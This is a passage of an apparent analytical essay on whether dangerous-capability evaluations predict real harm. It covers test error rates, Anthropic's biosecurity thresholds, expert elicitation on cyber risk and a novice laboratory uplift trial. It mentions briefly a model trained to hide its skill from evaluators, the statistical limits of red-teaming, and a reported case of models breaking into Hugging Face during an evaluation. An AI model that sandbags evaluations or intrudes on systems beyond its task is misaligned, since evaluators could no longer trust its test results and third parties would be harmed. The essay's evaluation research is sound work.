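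Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and specificity is the share of safe models that it passes. Following the 80% test is far better than having no policy, but it costs more than twice as much as restricting everything. In general, with π now standing for the share of models that are dangerous, s for sensitivity, t for specificity and C for the cost of a miss in false alarms, a pass justifies release only if

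s > 1 − (1 − π)t / (πC)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.81/10, so sensitivity has to exceed about 92%. Better specificity would barely lower this threshold, since even a test that never flagged a safe model would need a sensitivity above 91%.

The test with 80% sensitivity is worth following when a miss is between about 1.1 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where it can add restrictions later, and 100 times as bad for a model whose weights it publishes. The test would then be good enough for the first decision but useless for the second. The share of dangerous models also matters. If one in fifty were dangerous, a pass would leave a 0.45% chance of danger, and the developer could release the model even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

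A second test might help. If it has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent, and the developer releases only models that pass both, then only 4% of dangerous models get through. A model that passes both has a 0.55% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough. But two tests often miss the same model for the same reason, such as poor elicitation. If safe models still have an 81% chance of passing both, the second test has to flag about 64% of the dangerous models that the first one missed for the risk to be low enough. Five question sets run with the same weak prompting might be barely more reassuring than one.

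### Where the error rates could come from

This calculation depends only on the error rates, the share of dangerous models and how bad each kind of error would be, not on what the test measures. Someone still has to supply the error rates, so the calculation may not favor people who judge evaluations by their predictions as much as it appears to.

Measuring a test's sensitivity directly requires running it on models already known to be dangerous. To be 95% confident that sensitivity exceeds 92%, an evaluator would need the test to flag 36 such models in a row, because 0.92³⁶ is just under 5%. Nobody has close to 36 models that have demonstrably enabled biological attacks, and developers should hope never to have them.

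Evaluators can estimate the rates indirectly. They could use uplift in laboratory trials in place of attacks, although SecureBio counts only one trial so far that was large enough. They could train a copy of a capable model to hide its skill and see whether a team that hasn't been told finds out, which would measure one cause of misses. Or they could list every way a dangerous model might get a low score, such as refusals, weak tools or untested areas of virology, and estimate how often each happens. That last estimate is only as good as the evaluator's understanding of what the test measures. Construct validity therefore still matters when the decision sets the standard, because without a record of outcomes, evidence about what a test measures is one of the few ways to get the numbers the decision depends on.

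The cost of a miss is no easier to estimate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to express AI companies' thresholds in terms of expected harm. For each type of attack j,

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of attempts a year, Pⱼ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and hⱼ is the harm from a success. The AI model's contribution is expected harm with it minus expected harm without it. They then multiply this by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a company's servers, less for restricted access and possibly more for published weights.

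For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of worldwide damage of roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe the success probabilities, attack volumes and exposure factors as their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to set any numerical minimum.

They also found that companies base their thresholds on different things. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refer to what a model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and enough evidence to judge whether it has crossed one may not be enough for the other.

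The calculation is still useful when the inputs are guesses, because it shows which guesses matter. If a developer thinks that at least one model in ten is dangerous, and that a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluation needs a sensitivity above roughly 92% before a passing score can justify release. If the developer can't defend a sensitivity that high, it should restrict the model whatever the score.

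### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic followed a similar rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds filters to block such help and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy at the time required a higher standard unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the relevant threshold.

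Anthropic's uplift trial came closest to testing the threshold directly. According to the system card, the report published with the model, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
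|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the danger.

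That was the right reading of such a small trial. The system card doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations among about nine people per group, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are margins of error on the averages, the uncertainty is greater. Either way, the true ratio could easily be above 2.8.

The thresholds are harder to defend. Ho and Berg point out that the upper threshold, five times the internet group's 25%, would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached it, however dangerous, and Anthropic did not publish the range of scores. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would be out of reach for the same reason if it means a difference of 80 percentage points. Ho and Berg also complain that readers can't tell where the thresholds came from or what the grading rubric contains.

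The other results were mixed. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would count as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity staff thought the model substantially increased risk in parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the threshold of 27, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

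The Virology Capabilities Test had almost no influence on the decision. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the virologists' score of 22.1%, and Anthropic had released it under the lower standard. Anthropic evidently didn't consider that score strong enough evidence of real danger to trigger stricter safeguards by itself.

The trial on plans has a similar gap. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that written plans leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. The company ran an eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 and saw no benefit from Claude. But everyone, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks, which left little room for a model to help.

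None of this shows that Opus 4 could enable a novice to build a working weapon. Ho and Berg say that existing evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models can do this, but they still think Anthropic was largely justified. Both judgements make sense if the standard of evidence depends on the decision. The filters targeted a narrow set of topics and added only a moderate amount of computation, and Anthropic could remove them if later tests were reassuring. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards before they became essential, which would be useful whether or not Opus 4 was dangerous.

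### The threshold judgements of 2026

Anthropic's newer models have made the rule-out much harder. In February 2026 the company adopted a third version of its policy. According to *Section 2*, a page of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones that could be worse than anything in history.

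For CB-1, Anthropic has mostly stopped trying to show that its strongest models are safe. According to the notes, Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold, and in July Anthropic said it would treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This continues the approach of 2025, since treating a model as dangerous requires much less evidence than proving that it is.

For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic claims that its models have not crossed the threshold. A test used to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs very high sensitivity. According to a companion page of notes, *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic based its claim about Mythos Preview on weaknesses in the model's scientific judgement. The model over-engineered its designs, was bad at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and struggled with problems that needed a new approach. Anthropic also had experts grade plans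 from another uplift trial. This evidence bears directly on the threshold and is much more informative than a multiple-choice score. But a team of experts could correct some of those weaknesses, since experts are good at picking the workable plan out of several.

Other judgements rely on comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. If the stronger model can't help to create a novel weapon, a weaker one presumably can't either. This is a sensible way to save effort, but if Anthropic has misjudged the stronger model, it repeats the mistake for every model it judges by comparison. And if the stronger model had tighter safeguards, the comparison doesn't show whether the weaker model's safeguards are adequate.

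In 2025 Anthropic had itself warned that comparing each model with its predecessor could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small improvements hides the crossing of an important threshold. It refused to treat one such comparison as strong grounds for ruling out a more serious level of danger. Comparison with a stronger model avoids that problem only until the company builds an even stronger one. Anthropic then has to make a fresh judgement, and in June 2026 it called its judgement for Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than those for earlier models.

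The wording of the threshold has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an outside database of company policies, records that CB-2 used to cover assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could greatly help a competent team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, and it would then seem to meet only the old description. On Kane's approach, a new claim needs a new argument, and evidence gathered for the old wording may not be enough. The change would also be easier to trust if someone other than the developer had approved it.

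By September 2026, Anthropic was making two decisions about a single model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. The evidence about what the model can do is the same for both, so any difference in how Anthropic treats them has to come from who gets access and how much harm a mistake would do.

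MCNAIR's outside review of the decision that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 found a dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for that threshold since May. Expert judgement may well be the best evidence available, since automated tests capture so little of the question, but nobody knows how often a panel of experts would miss a model that could help to build a novel weapon. Meehl and Grove could compare experts with formulas only because they had records of what happened afterwards, and nobody has such a record for these panels.

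## Whether there is observed harm to predict

No publicly known epidemic or mass-casualty attack has come from someone using an AI model to make a biological weapon.

Predictive validity can't be calculated because no model has yet contributed to a catastrophe. Let yᵢ be 1 if model i contributes to a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, so that every yᵢ so far is 0. The denominator of the correlation r between test scores and outcomes contains Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², which is then also 0, so r is undefined. Unlike a low r, an undefined r is not evidence that the test is bad.

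A single catastrophe would barely help show whether a test is valid, because the result would depend on which model one attacker happened to choose. With one event among n models, the correlation r between score and harm equals z/√(n − 1), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score of the model involved exceeds the average. If one of ten models contributed to a disaster, r would be 0.5 if that model's score was 1.5 standard deviations above average, and 0 if its score was average.

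### What ten quiet releases show

It is tempting to conclude from the absence of catastrophe that the risk is small. Suppose a developer has released ten models, each with the same independent probability p of leading to a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)¹⁰. For n releases, the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of no catastrophe is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten releases without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 26% per release. A hundred such releases would lower the limit to 3%, and it would take 299 to get below 1%.

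The 26% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since the same record is compatible with no risk at all. Where someone should put the risk within that range depends mostly on what they believed before seeing the record. Someone who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would now put the risk from the next release at about 8%. Someone who began with an estimate of 0.1%, held as firmly as if it came from a thousand earlier releases, would still estimate 0.1%.

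Even the 26% is probably too low for the next model. It holds only if all the releases are alike, but new models are usually more capable than old ones. Attacks also take time to plan, so the latest models have had little time to contribute to one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. Suppose the harmful share of replies is either p₁ or some lower rate p₀. If all n test prompts come back clean, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

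Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

When Λ is near 1, the clean result is hardly evidence about which rate is correct. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a 43% chance after a clean result.

The table gives the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds when the lower rate is half the higher one.

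| Higher harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks can provide a lot of information about common harms but are orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

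The table assumes that the prompts are independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. If each template had 25 variants whose results were slightly correlated (0.1), 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A clean result also isn't evidence about real use unless the test prompts resemble what people will ask.

Skilled testers can do much better than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team's campaign against a model succeeds 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. But if the campaign also succeeded against safe models 90% of the time, a failure would leave the odds unchanged. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, Kaur wants evaluators to try the campaign on a positive control, a model already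 known to have the capability. For biological weapons, where no attack has shown which models have it, they would need a theory of what the capability consists of.

### How safeguards hide the harm

A developer that takes a high score seriously will put safeguards on the model. If the safeguards work, they prevent the harm that would have shown the score was right.

Suppose that, without safeguards, each high-scoring model would contribute to ten serious incidents a year and each low-scoring model to two. The developer adds safeguards to the high-scoring models that stop 80% of their incidents. Every model then contributes to two incidents a year, and the score appears useless for predicting harm. If the safeguards stop 95% instead, each high-scoring model contributes to one incident every two years, and a high score appears to predict safety. A model that the developer never releases has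 no outcome to compare with its score.

Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and no known biological attack has followed. That is consistent with a sceptic's claim that the warning was exaggerated. It is also consistent with what Anthropic could reply, which is that the safeguards worked or were a sensible precaution in any case.

Developers can partly get around this problem by counting the requests their filters block, although this measures interest more than danger, because a filter may stop a novelist along with an attacker, and nobody learns what either would have achieved. Researchers can also study models with published weights, whose safeguards users can remove. If such a model reached the score that had led another company to restrict its own model, the harm that followed would be weak evidence of what the restrictions had prevented, because the two models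 would have different users and defenders would have had extra time to prepare. Removing safeguards from a random selection of public models would answer the question, but nobody should do it.

### Asking experts about malware

When outcome data are missing, researchers can ask experts what a score implies. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking contests. Each task comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, a rough measure of difficulty.

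In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to consider a gang that has used targeted emails to get into a large American company's systems and now has to develop and deploy malware. As a baseline, they gave the experts an estimate from professional forecasters that the gang has a 25% chance of succeeding without AI. They presented five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, from one that took the fastest team seven minutes to one that took five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve.

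SaferAI invited 20 experts to the two-hour workshop, which allowed 15 minutes for each task. Eleven accepted and seven stayed to the end. The researchers excluded two of the seven because they had misunderstood the question. They interpreted the remaining answers to mean that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model that had mastered the benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

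Those ranges hide a sharp disagreement between two groups of experts, who held separate discussions. On the fourth task, the three people in one group who gave estimates ended between 55% and 60%, while the two in the other group both ended at 33%. The first group thought that many gangs have limited technical skill, and that the harder tasks come close to real malware work. The second group thought that few criminals know how to use a model well, and that the tasks are isolated puzzles while real operations are messy.

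The gap between the groups was about 25 percentage points, much larger than the 5 to 10 points of uplift that the study attributed to existing models. Discussion within a group also had a strong effect. On the first task, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after talking to colleagues for about five minutes. Some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had raised their estimates.

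SaferAI followed this with a much larger exercise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each one,

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) is itself a product of the probabilities that the attacker completes each step of the attack, given that they completed the previous one, so modest errors in these probabilities multiply. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, it succeeds 3.1% of the time. Raising each step's probability to 60% raises the attack's to 7.8%, about two and a half times as high.

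Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part, and they covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts mostly agreed with the human ones about the probabilities of individual steps, but gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

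Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This is clearly right, since two ways of filling in the same model gave results that differ tenfold. Readers can still use the numbers to see precisely where people disagree.

### Asking experts about epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments). The median expert put the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The median expert said 1.5% when asked to assume that AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

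Most respondents didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare OpenAI's o3 with teams of virologists, and found that AI had already reached that level by April 2025.

Taken literally, the survey implies that the experts' estimate of the risk should have risen fivefold at once, but some evidence suggests it didn't. A later survey by the same institute, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again found a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028. The researchers began planning that survey four months after o3's result.

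The two surveys had different panels, so comparing them is only suggestive. The later respondents may have expected safeguards to cancel out the extra risk, or they may not have known about o3. They may also have decided that the virology test meant less than people had thought, since an AI model had passed it years early. In that last case, the 1.5% was never a stable forecast from the score, because it depended on a belief about the test that changed as soon as a model did well. The same panel also overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory trial, so its other forecasts should be treated with some caution.

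It would take too long to learn from history whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth. By the formula Kaur uses, the odds between the two would shift tenfold toward 0.3% only after about 190 years without such an epidemic.

Safeguards make the comparison even harder. The institute asked experts to suppose that AI allowed half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, a world with this capability and these safeguards would have only one more such epidemic every thousand years than the world they expect by default.

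### Righetti's model of bioterrorism

The survey respondents could arrive at a probability however they liked. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, instead builds one up from its parts. He considers attacks by one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He divides potential attackers into people with laboratory doctorates in biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. In outline, the model is

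annual probability ≈ E × Σₖ Aₖ Lₖ (1 − Oₖ) Rₖ

For each group k, A is the number of people, L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, O is the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. A sixth parameter is the number of deaths if it does.

In the main scenario, AI raises L for science and engineering graduates from about 1% to 11% and also helps people plan. Without further safeguards, the annual probability rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement with Righetti's estimates is weaker support than it seems, because they were reviewing his report and may have anchored on his figures.

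Righetti defines the laboratory part of his model's scenario by the result of an uplift trial, so researchers can test whether a particular AI model meets it. This leaves much less guesswork between a score and uplift than a mapping that starts from quiz questions.

But no trial measures R. Righetti's central estimate is that about three in every hundred million capable graduates would try to make a virus in a given year, and he doubles this in the scenario with AI. If the true share were ten times as high, that group would contribute ten times as much to the risk. He bases such estimates on past cases, comparisons with other kinds of event, interviews and a forecasting survey.

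Forecasts of this kind have a poor record of producing agreement. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. He also notes that two specialists using similar models reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, pointed out that checking predictions of rare events against the past gives little information about how good the predictions are.

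### Why these forecasts still depend on what the test measures

Someone who wants to judge tests by their predictions can't avoid the question of construct validity by having experts map scores to probabilities. An expert who has never seen the outcome can only make that mapping by deciding what the score measures and how that ability would help an attacker.

SaferAI's two groups had the same scores and the same baseline, but they disagreed about whether solving Cybench tasks is evidence of skill at real malware development, which is a question of construct validity. Averaging their answers does not show which group was right. Murray and colleagues themselves suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements are meaningful for real-world use.

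Experts cannot correct their mapping against a later count of actual cases, as OpenAI can with its forecasts of everyday misbehaviour, so the mapping can be no better than their theory of the test.

The mappings are still useful because they turn a vague dispute into claims that can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. Researchers could give gang-level hackers a model that solves the hardest Cybench tasks and measure how much it improves their success in a realistic exercise. The improvement should be large if the first group is right and very small if the second is.

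### Cyberattacks as an observable outcome

Criminals break into computer systems every day, which gives researchers enough real attacks to study. Cybersecurity therefore looks like the best field for testing whether dangerous-capability scores predict harm.

The tests are also closer to the harm. The UK AI Security Institute gives models isolated puzzles, but it also has them attack simulated networks, where they must link many steps, such as finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. This partly answers the complaint of SaferAI's second group that puzzles leave out how real problems are connected.

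In a simulation, evaluators know which model they are running, how many attempts it makes and how far each attempt gets. They can also repeat the attack with another model. But the results depend on the network and defences they choose. If nobody is watching for intruders, a model that sets off every alarm can do as well as a stealthy one, although a real security team might stop the first model in minutes.

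Real intrusions involve actual defences and victims. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI systems meaningfully helped attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Together with the simulations, such cases make it very hard to argue that AI models can't contribute to serious attacks.

The records are much less useful for determining whether higher-scoring models contribute to more harm, partly because it is hard to establish which model, if any, was used in an incident. A victim sees an intruder's activity on its network, which may not show whether the intruder used AI, let alone which model. The developer can sometimes find out from its users' accounts, but not if the intruder ran the model on his own computer. Recorded incidents will therefore tend to involve models from companies that monitor their users closely. If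 those companies also make the highest-scoring models, scores will correlate with recorded incidents even if they are unrelated to how many incidents actually occur.

The records also lack the total number of attempts, because investigators are least likely to hear about attacks that fail, so they rarely know the success rate. Suppose they link 40 intrusions to model A and four to model B. If criminals made twenty times as many attempts with A, then each attempt with B was twice as likely to succeed, even though A looks ten times as dangerous from the counts alone.

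Even a complete count of attacks that used AI would not show how many happened because of it. If 25% of attacks succeed without AI and 35% succeed with it, as in SaferAI's figures, and AI never makes an attacker fail, then 25 of every 35 successful attacks with AI would have succeeded anyway. Blaming AI for all 35 would overstate its effect by a factor of 3.5.

The Hugging Face intrusion avoids the attribution problem, because OpenAI ran the models and had its own records. It shows that the models could compromise a real organisation's systems. But it was one event, in which the models were already taking part in a hacking exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often a criminal would succeed with their help.

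Collecting more incidents will not solve these problems by itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's account of its general approach, describes a study that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. The researchers used the incidents to choose typical attack scenarios, but they still had to ask experts which steps take up most of an attacker's resources.

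### Incident databases

Another possible source of outcomes is the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm from AI of all kinds. A project at MIT uses AI models to classify the reports, including by the severity of the harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement about severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

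Unreliable ratings make any test look worse at predicting. If a benchmark's scores contain no measurement error, and ρ is the reliability of the severity ratings, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √ρ

With ρ at 0.31, a benchmark that predicted true severity perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.56, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.33. Ten incidents are far too few to estimate ρ precisely, and averaging several reviewers' ratings would raise it. Still, the calculation shows why a weak correlation with recorded harm wouldn't be enough to reject a test.

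Several AI models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Using such models makes it cheaper to classify thousands of reports, but the reviewers' agreement of 0.31 is a low standard. Better classification also can't supply facts that the reports leave out, such as which model an attacker used or how many attempts failed.

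### The data that would settle it

Cybersecurity researchers could get much better evidence than this. For real attacks, AI developers, victims and the firms that investigate intrusions would need to share their records with an independent body. For each attempt, including failures, it would need to know:

- which model the attacker used, if any, and whether its safeguards were working
- how skilled the attacker was and how well the target defended itself
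- how far the attack got and how much damage it did

Such records would still not show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Researchers could measure this with an experiment on real networks whose owners have agreed, much as companies already pay professional hackers to test their defences. They would randomly assign hackers of ordinary skill to work with or without a model and count the successes. If the true success rates were SaferAI's 25% and 35%, about 330 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would be expensive, but a government or a large company could afford it.

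One experiment would measure only one model's uplift, so to test whether scores predict uplift, researchers would have to repeat it with several models that have a mix of high and low scores and no safeguards, and register a forecast before each trial. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so the scores should also predict uplift better than the models' release dates do.

If scores passed that test, a developer would have good reason to use them to forecast how much a model helps ordinary hackers. The scores would be weaker evidence about expert attackers, and no evidence about how many people want to attack.

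Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for biological weapons, because its final step would be an attack. Researchers can safely go only as far as uplift trials with harmless laboratory tasks.

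## Whether biology benchmark scores predict laboratory success

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them AI models. Of the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. The best of those models had beaten expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and anyone who read that score as a forecast of practical help would have expected the group with models to do much better.

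### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them came from biological fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions.

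The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and, later, GPT-5. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result. The internet group could read papers and forums and watch videos, but could not use chatbots. Nobody in either group could ask an outsider for help.

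The tasks imitate reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. After a pipetting exercise came three core tasks:

- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA into two specified rings called plasmids
- virus production, in which the cells have to make a harmless virus

The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

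The table compares the two groups. The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Task | Gain with models, percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
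| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Models most plausibly helped with cell culture. With them, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, which is a significant difference (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because having a model might affect who keeps attending. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

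### What the intervals exclude

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

The results are compatible with a doubling, which is well inside the interval, but not with a fivefold increase, the ratio that Anthropic had treated as significant additional risk in its trial of written plans. The comparison with that trial is loose, because a ratio of plan scores is not the same as a ratio of people who finish laboratory work.

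The gain in percentage points can be estimated more precisely than the ratio. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, a gain of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The results clearly exclude a gain that large but not the ratio, because doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The gain is more useful for estimating risk, since it measures how many extra people could do the work. Its upper limit of about seven in a hundred is much less reassuring if many people are trying than if few are.

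The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues express this in odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so with success rates p₁ with models and p₀ without,

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Given how few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12% with models) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%).

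A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that models made no important difference. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers who get such a result run an equivalence test. The researcher states the largest uplift she would consider harmless, then checks whether the data exclude anything larger. Active Site's trial would pass with a limit of fivefold, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, but would fail with a limit of twofold. So the trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but not the claim that they gave no meaningful help.

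Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a single Bayesian analysis. They assumed that models have similar but not identical effects on different tasks, and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a new task of the same general kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the analysis's assumptions are right. The probability of any benefit is about 86%.

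This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the researchers did this analysis only because the planned ones had too few successes, and its extra precision depends on the tasks being alike. Much of the information comes from pipetting and cell culture, the tasks novices found easiest.

The figure of 1.42 is also for one task, while a real project has many in a row. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.9 times as likely to succeed. Gains did not seem to compound like that here. The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

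### Progress through the steps

Scoring only completed tasks treats someone who fails near the end of a task the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues had therefore registered a milestone for each task, such as keeping the cells healthy through one generation instead of three. In cell culture, 75% of the model group reached the milestone, compared with 65% of the internet group. The figures were 29% and 24% in cloning, 18% and 9% in RNA measurement, and 13% for both groups in virus production. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself.

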